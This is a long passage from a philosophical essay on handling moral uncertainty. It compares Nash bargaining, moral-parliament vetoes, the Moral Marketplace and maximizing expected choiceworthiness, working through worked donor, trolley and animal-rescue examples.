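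| Option | First theory | Second theory | No Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gather honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gather by any means | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1 |

If the donor does nothing when the talks fail, the No Deceit delegate rejects the dishonest plan but accepts the honest one. The other two delegates gain 0.6 each from honest gathering, so a unanimity rule selects it. The No Deceit delegate's objection reduces their possible gain by a seventh, whereas the Hands Off delegate's objection eliminated it.

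A delegate who enforces a constraint can still accept a great deal of resource gathering, unlike one who objects to gathering itself. Some constraint delegates might represent absolute bans on lying or coercion, or a ban on profiting from certain trades. Delegates who might refuse gathering itself include those representing the views that wealth or power corrupts whoever holds it, that we must rescue those in need today, or that humans should interfere less with the rest of nature.

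Even so, the No Deceit delegate does not object to honest gathering but gains nothing from it. If agreement requires every delegate to gain, these delegates have not agreed to gather.

A constraint delegate may sometimes have a reason of its own to want more resources. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier paper by one of Kaczmarek's co-authors, describes a transplant surgeon who has some credence in both utilitarianism and deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they do more good. She could murder one patient and use the organs to save five others. The two theories disagree about this only because organs are scarce. If she had as many as she needed, neither would want her to murder anyone. Similarly, a donor with more honest money may face fewer occasions on which deceit looks worthwhile. (A larger fund could also bring her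 more such occasions, in which case a far-sighted constraint delegate would oppose even honest gathering.)

### When every product is zero

The bargaining formula can't rank the acceptable deals in the No Deceit table. The No Deceit delegate can never gain, so every acceptable deal has a Nash product of zero, as with the satisfied delegate who had no use for more money. Honest gathering therefore scores the same as doing nothing, although two delegates much prefer honest gathering and the third is indifferent.

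Without the No Deceit delegate, the remaining two would choose to deceive the investors, so leaving it out would be a mistake, even though leaving out the satisfied delegate seemed sensible.

It doesn't help much to find the delegate some small gain. Suppose honest gathering lowers the chance that the donor will deceive someone later by ten percentage points, so that No Deceit scores it at 0.1, and dishonest gathering still scores −1. The products are now positive. But the Nash solution allows lotteries, and the other delegates can use one to eat into the 0.1. If the donor gathers dishonestly with probability ε and honestly otherwise, they maximize

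(0.6 + 0.1ε)^0.99 × (0.1 − 1.1ε)^0.01

which is highest when ε is 0.03. The solution is a 3% chance of deceiving the investors. No Deceit's delegate still gains from this deal, so it has no grounds for a veto, yet few people who believed in a ban on deceit would regard it as a way of keeping to the ban.

The better approach is to let the constraint limit the options. The donor first removes every plan that involves deceit, including lotteries with deceit as a possible result. The delegates for the other two theories then bargain over what remains and choose honest gathering. The result is the same if talks fail and a random dictator decides, provided the dictator can choose only from the shorter list, because honest gathering is then both delegates' favourite.

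Lloyd's paper offers another remedy, which is to replace the Nash solution with a rule called Position Maximin. This rule needs only each delegate's ranking of the possible deals. It first discards any deal that is worse for someone than no deal and any deal that allows a Pareto improvement. For each remaining deal, it then calculates the fraction of the remaining deals that each delegate likes no better, and it selects the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. In the No Deceit table, only honest gathering survives the first step, so the rule selects it. Delegates can still veto deals, however, so in the Hands Off table the rule selects doing nothing if that is what follows failed talks.

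### What a violation weighs

Under MEC, a constraint is one more set of numbers. The dishonest plan scores −w under No Deceit, where w is the weight of a violation. Honest gathering has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.99 × 0.6, or 0.594, and dishonest gathering has 0.693 − 0.01w. The two plans tie when w is 9.9, about 14 times the 0.7 that either cause can gain from the dishonest plan. If w is any lower, the donor deceives her investors.

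Whoever chooses w decides what a firefighting robot does in an example from Szabo and colleagues. The robot gives 0.99 credence to a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 to an absolute duty to save anyone it finds in immediate danger. It can save a collapsed person in the room on its right or break into the room on its left, where it would save two people on average but may find nobody. The left room scores −1 and the right room −2 under the utilitarian theory, compared with −10,000 and −1,000 under the theory of absolute duty.

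Under MEC the left room comes to −100.99 and the right room to −11.98, so the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues regard this as a fault in MEC and say that the large numbers represent the force of the obligation. The result would flip if the duty's two scores were less than 99 apart instead of 9,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which gap is closer to the truth.

Giving No Deceit an infinite weight to make its prohibition absolute would rule out far more than deceit. Honest gathering carries some risk of deceit, perhaps because an employee could mislead an investor without the donor's knowledge. If that risk is r and the weight is w, honest gathering is worth 0.594 − 0.01rw, which beats doing nothing as long as rw is below 59.4. The donor can accept a risk of nearly 6% if the weight is 1,000, but only about one in 17,000 if it is a million. If the weight is infinite, she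 can accept no risk, however small her credence in No Deceit. Doing nothing probably carries some tiny risk of deceit too, so every option ends up infinitely bad and MEC can't rank them.

The veto has the same defect, though less obviously. If doing nothing scores 0 for No Deceit and honest gathering scores −r, the delegate vetoes the deal even when r is one in a million.

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, whom Lloyd discusses, replies that deontological rules apply mainly to intentional acts. Adding a risk changes which act a person performs, and doesn't turn it into a fraction of the forbidden one. On this view, running an honest business in which someone may do wrong is not a small amount of deceit. Plans can then be either allowed or forbidden under No Deceit, and the donor can rule out the forbidden ones without giving up every slightly risky plan. Lloyd is interested in the argument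 because it implies that Nash bargaining, which assumes that each theory values a gamble at the average of its possible results, does not apply to such theories. If Tenenbaum is right, constraints should not be included in the Nash product.

### Constraint delegates who have to bargain

None of the main accounts of moral parliaments gives constraints special treatment. Kaczmarek and colleagues come closest to the issue in a case they call Trolley. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man with a heavy backpack into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in a theory that forbids it because he has not waived his right against bodily harm. A compromise wouldn't help, because even if you could save one of the strangers by dangling the man's legs over the track, you would still violate his right completely.

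The two delegates have nothing to trade. In one version of the Moral Marketplace, the lottery for control of the decision gives a 10% chance that you push the man to his death. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one of them finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. In their other version, the delegates bargain as though there will be a lottery, but you then take whichever action was most likely to win, so you don't push.

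Both versions give a sensible enough answer when the constraint has 90% of the credence, but the donor's No Deceit has only 1%. Under the lottery, she deceives her investors with a probability of 99%, and no deal can improve on this for all three delegates. If she instead takes the action most likely to win the lottery, she deceives them for certain, and No Deceit has no effect on what she does until her credence in it reaches a half. If the talks are assumed to end in inaction, however, even a constraint with such low credence has a complete veto.

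When the decision is about money, the Marketplace offers a constraint delegate something else to do. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to a dispute over gossip. If I know embarrassing things about you and have a legal right to repeat them, you can pay me to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The No Deceit delegate could likewise pay the others to gather honestly. Let c be its share of the donor's 100. It has no use for the money itself, so it can offer everything it would have after a year of honest investment, which is 120c. The others own 100(1 − c) and give up 20(1 − c) by forgoing dishonest growth. The payment covers their loss when

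120c ≥ 20(1 − c)

that is, when c is at least one-seventh, or about 14%. With 1% the delegate can offer 1.2 against a loss of 19.8, and the others turn it down.

This avoids both extremes, since a constraint has more bargaining power when its credence is higher and when breaking it would gain less. But it allows deceit if the gain is large enough, which No Deceit forbids whatever the gain. If deceit would multiply the money by 12 instead of 1.4, the delegate would need 90% of the credence to compensate the others for forgoing it.

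Kaczmarek and colleagues use the case Nets or Wheels, in which George can give his money away or buy his dream car, to oppose arguments that would oblige him to give. Giving is permissible on both his theories, but keeping the money may be gravely wrong on Singer's. It can therefore seem that George must give even if his credence in Singer's view is low, as long as it is not trivial. In the Marketplace, the Singer delegate controls only its own share of the money, and the common-sense delegate, which is indifferent, may spend the rest on the car. George has to give more as his credence in Singer's view rises.

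An indifferent delegate therefore can't block the others or be made to take part. The No Deceit delegate is indifferent to honest gathering, so it may invest its 1% of the money or leave it unused. Its choice matters little when only 1% is involved, but it would matter a great deal if the whole plan needed that delegate's active support.

In Newberry and Ord's account, delegates who want an absolute ban still have to win votes for it. Kira's 20 No Pork delegates negotiate like everyone else, and they can't gain seats by treating every meal as a grave matter. They can only choose whether to use their votes to pursue what they like or to avoid what they most dislike.

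Suppose instead that No Pork had a veto. Its delegates would rule out the pork pie and have no further interest in the choice of dinner. The linguine with clams would then have a better chance against the lentil curry, which Newberry and Ord otherwise expect to win. Giving one minority a veto could therefore hurt another, since the ten Animal Welfare delegates would lose an ally.

### Threats

A delegate who can make the outcome worse for the others may be able to demand concessions in return for not doing so. The No Pork delegates can try this even without a veto, because under proportional chances voting their votes change each dish's chance of winning. Suppose the invented scores for Kira's dinner stay the same, except that Human Welfare gives the linguine 9 instead of 8. It still gives the pork pie 10 and the curry 6. Suppose also that Vertebrate Welfare votes for the linguine and Animal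 Welfare for the curry throughout.

| What the delegates do | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry | Expected score for Human Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare votes for pork pie, No Pork for linguine | 40% | 50% | 10% | 9.1 |
| Both vote for linguine | 0% | 90% | 10% | 8.7 |
| Human Welfare votes for pork pie, No Pork for curry | 40% | 30% | 30% | 8.5 |

If No Pork votes for the linguine whatever Human Welfare does, Human Welfare does best to stick with the pie. But No Pork doesn't care whether the linguine or the curry wins, so it can credibly threaten to vote for the curry unless Human Welfare gives up the pie. Human Welfare then gives way, because that gets it 8.7 rather than 8.5.

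Other threats are plain sabotage. Suppose two delegates own 50 each and can have 140 next year if they pool the money. They start from equal positions, so the Nash solution gives each of them 70. Now suppose one announces that if the talks fail, it will spend 10 of its 50 on undoing 30 worth of the other's work. Without a deal, their scores would then be 40 and 20. Splitting the remaining 80 equally gives the delegate who made the threat 80 and the other 60, so the first gains 10 without carrying out the threat. If the other delegate makes the same threat, each gets 70 again, but each would have only 10 if the talks broke down.

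In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, each person first threatens what he will do if there is no agreement, and is committed to it, and the bargaining starts from those threats. This would be alarming if the parties were moral theories, as a result from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. They ask when the Nash solution to a choice between two options would follow a theory with very low credence.

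Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores gathering at 1 and doing nothing at 0, and a theory with 1% credence has the opposite scores. If failed talks would leave the unlikely theory at 0 and the likely one below −99, the bargaining solution is to do nothing for certain. The likely theory's delegate has so much to lose if talks fail that it gives up gathering entirely to prevent that. A small delegate who could choose what happens after failed talks would therefore look for the outcome that the large delegate rates worst.

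The simplest defence is to deny the delegates that choice. The random dictator point and the Marketplace's default both do this, because they depend only on what each theory really favours. A theory about malaria doesn't recommend sabotaging other charities, so its delegate can't gain by promising to. Newberry and Ord similarly note that because the delegates are imaginary, a designer could sidestep voters' incentive to misrepresent their preferences.

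This does not remove bargaining power that comes from sincere hostility. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lloyd argues that payments between delegates deal with harmful choices. A delegate who uses its right in a way that another finds harmful gives up the payment it could have received for using it differently, so the harm counts as a cost to the delegate who causes it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it means that a theory can do better in the bargain because its favourite project appals the others. A threat is also not always easy to tell from a preference. For example, when No Pork votes for curry, it votes for a dish that its own view fully permits.

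### Whom the veto protects

Letting an unlikely theory veto an option has some appeal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that someone almost certain of consequentialism, on which only results matter, could arguably be right to balk at killing one person for a somewhat greater good, because she still has some credence in a rule against killing. A veto also protects a minority from a bare majority more thoroughly than proportional chances voting, which gives a small minority only a small chance of winning.

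But a veto protects only those minorities who like the default. If the donor's money is already in the shared investment and stays there when the talks fail, she keeps gathering resources, and the Hands Off delegate can't stop her. The delegate with 60% of the credence is as stuck as the one with 1%, since neither can move her away from the default.

The bias grows with the number of theories. Suppose a donor takes twenty unlikely theories seriously, and each has an independent 10% chance of ranking a given plan below doing nothing. The chance that no delegate vetoes the plan is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Adding an identical copy of a theory changes nothing, because its delegate would veto the same plans. But adding a theory with a different ranking can rule out more plans and never allow new ones, so a donor who takes more theories seriously tends to have fewer options.

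Measuring gains from a lottery reduces the influence of the status quo, but it penalizes caution. In Lloyd's example, a theory with 60% credence favours health charities and is risk-averse, so it values a guaranteed 36% of the budget as much as a 60% chance of all of it. The opposing theory has 40% credence and is risk-neutral. The Nash solution measured from the random dictator point gives the health charities only half the money. Their delegate still has a veto, but it is so averse to the lottery that it is less willing to use the veto than a less risk-averse delegate would be. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should receive less money because of its attitude to risk. The result is especially odd for constraints, since their defenders are often cautious.

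One could also deny a veto to any theory below some minimum credence, say 5%. That would take away Hands Off's veto, but a theory would then gain full veto power by moving from 4.9% to 5.1%. This would matter most with constraints, where a slight change in a donor's credences could turn a forbidden plan into the recommended one.

The case for a veto is much stronger when it covers the means of gathering resources than when it covers gathering itself. A donor who rules out deceit gives up 20 of a possible 140 and can still serve every theory she takes seriously. If she lets Hands Off block the investment, she gives up all 140 for a view she thinks is 99% likely to be false. This comparison assumes that she can make nearly as much money honestly, but some kinds of influence may be impossible to gain that way. If she could win high office only by making promises she didn't mean to keep, the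 No Deceit delegate's objection to the means would also be an objection to the goal.

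## Does maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommend anything different?

In the simplest version of the donor's choice, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) leads the donor to gather everything at exactly the same credences as one version of the Nash bargaining solution does, even though under MEC there are no delegates to satisfy.

### The same options under both rules

In the donor's original problem, spending on the first cause, spending on the second cause and gathering for an equal division score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If p is her credence in the first theory, the three options have an expected choiceworthiness of p, 1 − p and 0.7, so gathering wins when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The Nash solution gathers everything in the same range if it measures gains from each theory's worst outcome.

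The two rules differ outside that range.

| Credence in the first theory | Amount gathered under MEC | Amount gathered under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.69 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 83 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 3 |

Under MEC, the donor switches from gathering everything to spending everything on the first cause at a credence of 0.7, whereas the bargain changes gradually. At a credence of 0.8, the bargain's mixture of spending and gathering has an expected choiceworthiness of about 0.73, compared with 0.80 for spending everything on the first cause. By MEC's standard, the donor gives up about 0.07 to accommodate a theory they consider probably false.

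The ranges match because gathering gives both delegates the same gain. The Nash solution weights a small change in a delegate's score by that delegate's credence divided by that delegate's gain, so when the gains are equal, only the credences matter, as under MEC. If 80 of the later 140 went to the first cause and 60 to the second, MEC would recommend gathering everything for credences between 0.33 and 0.75, and the Nash solution would recommend it for credences between 0.4 and 0.8.

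MEC sometimes gathers more than the bargain does. At a credence of 0.6, MEC gathers all 100. The Nash solution gathers only about 88 if failed talks leave the decision to a random dictator, because the first delegate already expects 0.6 without a deal and holds out for some spending now.

So far the two theories have had equal stakes. Suppose instead that the first theory's stakes are k times as large, meaning that it values 100 spent on its cause k times as much as the second theory values 100 spent on its own. At even credences, MEC compares

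- k for spending on the first cause
- 1 for spending on the second cause
- 0.7k + 0.7 for gathering

These expected values leave out the factor of one-half that all three share. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommends gathering only when k is between about 0.43 and 2.33. The Nash solution is to gather everything, whatever the value of k.

Under MEC, higher stakes can offset lower credence. A donor with 80% credence in the first theory gathers resources if the second theory's stakes are between about 1.7 and 9.3 times as large as the first's. If the second theory's stakes are even larger, she spends everything on the second cause.

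### When the donor can choose the division

Patient delegates who could bargain over the division always preferred gathering. MEC also recommends gathering, but it can divide the money differently. At a credence of 0.8 and with equal stakes, each pound spent on the first cause next year adds four times as much expected choiceworthiness as a pound spent on the second. The donor therefore gathers everything and gives all 140 to the first cause, whereas the asymmetric Nash solution gives the causes 112 and 28. If the second theory's stakes were five times as large, MEC would give all 140 to the second cause, but the Nash division would not change.

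Gathering is hardly a compromise in this case. The donor waits because the theory that will get the money favours waiting, and she would do the same if she were certain of that theory. How the other theory values delay doesn't matter. Suppose she has 60% credence in the survival theory and 40% in the poverty theory, which values a pound next year at only 60p today. If the stakes are equal, investing everything for survival is worth 0.6 × 140 = 84, and spending everything on poverty today is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, so MEC invests everything. If the poverty theory's stakes were more than 2.1 times the survival theory's, MEC would spend everything on poverty today. It never selects the deal that gave 72 to survival and 68 to poverty.

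### Why MEC rarely splits

The case Torn Up, in which Jane must choose between deworming pills and soup kitchens, shows why MEC tends towards all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which it is the other way round. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the choiceworthiness of her donations is

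- 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the first theory
- d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the second

Weighting these by her credences gives

0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Each extra percentage point for deworming adds 0.8 to expected choiceworthiness, so under MEC Jane should give everything to deworming, for a total of 340. A 60–40 split scores 308. If her credence in the first theory were 51%, each point would add only 0.08, but she should still do the same. MEC would permit a split only if her credence were exactly 50%, in which case it would permit any division.

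MEC does recommend splitting when returns diminish. Suppose each theory values only its own cause, and the good done there rises with the square root of the money. Jane should then give about 69% to deworming and 31% to soup kitchens. If each doubling of the money did the same amount of good, she should split it 60–40, in proportion to her credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the proportional split as a coincidence, since it requires returns to diminish at exactly that rate.

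MEC can also recommend a compromise. In an example from Lloyd, one theory has 51% credence and scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and −10. The other has 49% credence and scores them at −10, 9 and 10. MEC recommends B, which neither theory ranks first, because its expected choiceworthiness is 9, compared with 0.2 for A and −0.2 for C.

Newberry and Ord use a diagram to show which compromises MEC can reach. It plots each option by its scores on the two theories. MEC treats options as equally good if they lie on the same straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on how the theories' stakes compare. The best option is the first one this line touches as it moves down from above all the options, keeping its slope. MEC never chooses an intermediate option that lies below the line joining the two extremes, because the moving line touches one of the extremes first, whatever its slope.

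Gathering lies above that line in the donor's case only because her money grows. If fees reduced it to 90, gathering would score (0.45, 0.45), and no credences or stakes would lead MEC to choose it. Newberry and Ord think we sometimes want such an option, for instance when each extreme is barely conscionable on one of the theories. The Nash solution would choose gathering only if lotteries were unavailable, because a fair coin toss between the two causes scores 0.5 on both theories and so has a higher product.

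### Waiting in order to learn

MEC also gives the donor a reason to wait that doesn't depend on growth. Suppose her credences are even, the stakes are equal, and a year of study has an 80% chance of favouring the true theory. If she spends today, she has an even chance of picking the true theory's cause, so her expected choiceworthiness is 0.5. If she waits and then funds the cause her studies favour, it is 0.8. With 40% growth, it rises to 1.12. Waiting would be worthwhile even if her budget shrank from 100 to 63.

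Philosophers call this gain the value of moral information, and MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to it. The gain depends on her being free to act on what she learns. Under the rule that sends half of the money to each cause, waiting is worth 0.7 however much she studies. Information is therefore a reason to keep money uncommitted, which is not quite the same as a reason to gather more.

A test is also worthless under MEC if no result would change the decision. Here its value is 0.8 minus the donor's credence in the likelier theory, so it falls to zero when that credence reaches 0.8. At a credence of 0.9, even an unfavourable result would leave her credence in that theory at 0.69, and she would still fund its cause. At even credences, the test is worthless if one theory's stakes are at least four times the other's.

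Delegates who will divide the money by the donor's later credences both want her to study, even at a credence of 0.9, where the test is useless under MEC. The first delegate expects the test to raise its share from 90% to about 92%, and the second expects its share to rise from 10% to about 25%. Their preference is partly justified, since a proportional division responds to every change in credence, and on average the test moves money towards the true theory's cause. Under MEC, the money moves only if the donor's favourite changes. But when her credences are even, the test is more useful under MEC, with 80% of the money reaching the true theory's cause on average, compared with 68% under a proportional division.

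### Comparing the theories' scores

All these MEC results assume that the two theories' scores share a unit, meaning that it makes sense to say, for example, that the difference between two options on one theory is three times as large as a difference on the other. The theories don't need to share a zero point, because adding a constant to all of one theory's scores raises every option's total by the same amount.

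Critics doubt that theories generally share a unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast absolutist deontology, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, with scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse. There is no obvious way to say how many units of happiness a broken prohibition is worth. Christian Tarsney defends comparisons more modestly, arguing that some classes of theories have enough principles in common to support precise ones. Abdullah's two utilitarian theories look like a good candidate, since they agree about human welfare and disagree only about whether other animals count.

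However, even closely related theories can leave the choice of unit open. In a case called Mining Safari, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine ten giraffes trapped in one flooding mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others. Leaving both open saves some of each, and partly blocking both kills them all. You give equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a giraffe and a canary count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. The first two columns below give the scores from the paper, and the others show MEC's average calculated in three ways.

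| | Singer | Kagan | Average if a giraffe counts the same on both views | Average if a canary does | Average with each view scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEC recommends saving the canaries, saving the giraffes or leaving both shafts open, depending on the unit. The bargainers in the Moral Marketplace don't need a unit, and they leave both shafts open because scores of 16 and 8 beat the 15 and 7.5 they could expect from a coin toss. The scores of 16 and 8 seem to be a slip. In the case as described, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if both shafts stay open, which would make the scores 18 and 9, and all three methods would then favour leaving the shafts open.

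The last column uses normalization, which sets each theory's unit from the pattern of its own scores. Range normalization puts the same distance between every theory's best and worst options. Variance normalization gives every theory's scores the same spread around their average. The donor's two theories have had equal ranges from the start, so the finding that MEC gathers between 0.3 and 0.7 already depends on range normalization, unless there is an independent reason to think the stakes are equal.

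Normalization also makes the result depend on which options are available. Suppose the donor could make a disastrous investment that scores −9 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the first theory's range from 1 to 10. Rescaling then shrinks the differences among that theory's other options to a tenth of their former size. At even credences, spending on the second cause now averages 0.95 and gathering only 0.835, so MEC no longer recommends gathering.

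The Nash solution had the same trouble with Abdullah's grants, when the proposal to inject rats moved him from eradicating a disease to cash transfers. With even credences, MEC makes the same switch:

| Proposal | Average without the rat study | Average with the rat study |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Vegan leaflets | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disease eradication | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Rat study | – | 0 |

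These averages use range normalization, but variance normalization produces the same switch. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that setting the scale using only options on the Pareto frontier is again the remedy. They judge the two approaches about equally good in this respect. On this point, then, a donor who turns to bargaining because she distrusts comparisons between theories would gain little over one who normalizes.

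### Theories with enormous stakes

A donor who doesn't normalize faces fanaticism instead. Suppose she has 1% credence in one theory and 99% in its only rival. If she can divide the gathered money as she likes, MEC gives all 140 to the unlikely theory's cause once that theory's stakes are more than 99 times its rival's. If she has to split the gathered money equally, she gathers only when the ratio of stakes is between about 42 and 231, where the two theories' stakes are roughly equal after weighting by credence. Below that range she spends everything on the likelier theory's cause, and above it she spends everything on the unlikely theory's cause.

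In the case Lives or Souls, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine choosing between a malaria charity that will save a child's life and an Against Hell Foundation said to save people from eternal damnation. You have almost no faith in the religion behind the foundation, but it holds that a soul is worth astronomically more than a life. Suppose your credence in the religion is one in a million and, if it is true, the same donation would save one soul. Under MEC, you should fund the foundation if a soul is worth more than about a million lives. In the Moral Marketplace, the religion's delegate would control a millionth of the money.

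A fanatical theory could equally require gathering resources. If it valued only the number of people alive in a million years, MEC might require the donor to build up her fortune indefinitely because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is not completely clear that fanaticism is objectionable, or that we can avoid it without unreasonable drawbacks. Newberry and Ord explain the drawbacks with a result that Nick Beckstead proved for uncertainty about facts. It shows that any approach must be reckless, as fanaticism is, be timid, or violate transitivity, the principle that an option must beat whatever is beaten by something it beats. Under a timid approach, we would sometimes refuse a tiny reduction in the probability of success in return for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize.

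The Nash solution is more resistant because it does not depend on the size of a theory's numbers, though a very unlikely theory can still prevail if failing to reach an agreement would be disastrous enough for the others.

### Caution about moral risk

The difference between the rules can also be put in terms of risk. Taking the logarithm of the Nash product doesn't change which option has the highest product, but it turns the product into a sum:

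p₁ log(gain₁) + p₂ log(gain₂) + … + pₙ log(gainₙ)

This resembles the sum in MEC, with the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its score. Because the logarithm rises more slowly as a theory's gain grows, each extra unit adds less to the sum. The Nash solution therefore ranks an option that does fairly well on every theory above one that does very well on some and badly on others, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call moral risk aversion.

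They find this caution oddly selective. Suppose the donor has gathered 140, her credences are even, the stakes are equal, and each theory's worst outcome is 0. She could spend the money in three ways:

| How she spends the 140 | Expected scores | Expected choiceworthiness | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to each cause | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All to one cause, chosen by a fair coin | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
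| All to the first cause | 1.4 and 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

All three are equally good under MEC. The Nash solution rejects the third but ranks the first two equally, which prompted Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's doubts about the weighted coin. Since the Nash solution counts only expected scores, a venture with an even chance of leaving the donor with 280 or nothing to divide equally is as good as a safe 140. The Nash solution's caution therefore doesn't protect against an outcome that would be terrible under both theories.

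Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a defence of tossing a coin. If thousands of donors each tossed one, about half of the money would go to each cause. They reply that this uses a rule for one person's moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem among many people, and that we should settle the rule first.

They prefer MEC's treatment of splitting. MEC can recommend a split if the returns in such cases diminish. If the returns don't diminish, splitting is a mistake, however attractive it feels. Greaves adds that people have the same urge to hedge when they are unsure of the facts, and the Nash solution doesn't support hedging in that case.

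Lloyd describes how unreliable that urge can be. Investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund put four-fifths in shares. He accepts that such choices look like bias, but reports that his intuition in favour of splitting money between moral theories holds up much better on reflection. He also isn't sure he shares the objection to the weighted coin. Much of the case for proportional giving seems to rest on the intuition in favour of splitting, which other people may not have.

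### One bargain and a series of bargains

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that helps explain how the two rules are related. Suppose everyone in a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group's own ranking does too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

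If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its ranking depends only on the members' scores. If it also ranks lotteries by expected utility, it must value a lottery between two options at the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. A weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, is the only function of the scores that meets this requirement.

When Harsanyi's theorem is applied to theories instead of people, any rule that meets its conditions works like MEC with some set of weights, which stand for credence multiplied by stakes. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also doesn't cover the Nash solution, which breaks one of the conditions. The Nash solution ranks the first and second causes equally, since both have a product of zero, but it ranks a coin toss between them strictly higher. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good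 options is as good as either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this violation as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to MEC has to give up some axiom of expected utility theory.

A weighted sum can still match any single bargain. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, the Nash solution gathers 67 and spends 33 on the first cause. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two theories, spending everything on the first cause and gathering everything both score 0.7, as does every mixture of the two, so the Nash mixture is tied for best. A donor with a credence of 0.8 in the first theory would have these weights if the second theory's stakes were about 1.7 times the first's.

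A weighted sum can't always match the Nash solution if its weights have to stay the same from one bargain to the next. In the killing decision, Jenny's total utilitarian theory has 1 point at stake and her common-sense theory has 19. The Nash solution is a coin toss, so a weighted sum that permits it must give the utilitarian theory 19 times the weight of the common-sense theory. In the donation decision, the points at stake are reversed, and so are the weights needed, so no single pair of weights permits a coin toss in both decisions.

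Under MEC with equal fixed weights, Jenny should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, whether she takes the decisions together or separately, because each theory's score for the combination is the sum of its scores for the parts. But this advantage disappears if she rescales the theories for every decision. Range normalization would give each theory one point at stake in each decision, so both decisions would be ties, and MEC would allow her to kill someone and give the money to the homeless. MEC avoids this problem only if it has a unit of comparison that stays fixed across decisions, and critics think we lack such a unit.

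Gathering now and spending later is a series of this kind. A donor with fixed weights and an 80% credence in the first theory can decide today only whether to invest. She knows that next year she will give all 140 to the first cause, and she would have included that in a single plan for both years. Delegates who bargain afresh each year may turn down an investment that they would have accepted as part of a longer deal. (If the donor's credences drift without evidence, however, her weights change too, and MEC no longer keeps her to her original plan.)

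### The published verdicts

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of its selective attitude to moral risk and because its result depends on how one groups decisions. They thought the most plausible resistance would come from people worried about fanaticism. They also tentatively favoured MEC in the abstract of their working paper. In their 2024 article, they instead leave the question open, finding bargaining neither obviously superior to MEC nor clearly inferior.

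Kaczmarek and colleagues replied in 2025 by challenging the main argument for MEC, that expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts and we should treat moral uncertainty the same way unless something prevents it. They think the analogy is weak, since moral theories may lack a common measure like the money won at a casino. Using MEC also means looking for the best gamble between theories, while they find it more attractive to look for the best compromise, and they quote MacAskill himself once describing the problem that way. Finally, MEC almost never supports the proportional split they favour in Torn Up. They conclude that the case for MEC is far from settled, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

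The last two arguments will mainly persuade people who already want a compromise. A defender of MEC can say that the donor is trying to do what is right, not to be fair to imaginary delegates, and that she owes nothing to a cause favoured only by a false theory. Someone who agrees has no reason to give the less likely theory 28 of the 140.

The Marketplace improves on the Nash solutions that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examined. If returns are constant, a weighted coin toss would be just as good as splitting the money for two delegates with nothing else to trade. But delegates sign contracts only when both gain, so they don't agree to the toss and the money stays split, which answers the complaint about the coin in the simplest cases.

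A lottery can benefit both sides, as it would for the survival and poverty delegates, who could invest only by pooling their 60 and 40. Under the symmetric Nash solution, which the Marketplace uses, there is about a 51% chance that survival gets all 140 next year and a 49% chance that poverty gets all 100 today. If the donor instead took the option most likely to win, as in one of the versions that Kaczmarek and colleagues designed for indivisible choices, she would invest everything and later give it all to survival. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommends the same thing at equal stakes. The poverty delegate, who agreed to the lottery for a 49% chance of the whole budget, would then get nothing.

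## Do voting rules and working models give the same result?

The poverty delegate agreed to a lottery and then lost without a draw. Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting can, by design, treat delegates the same way. Each delegate has one vote, and they all bargain and vote as if an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. The agent then takes the option with the most votes, because a real lottery might lead her to do something that almost none of her theories support. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

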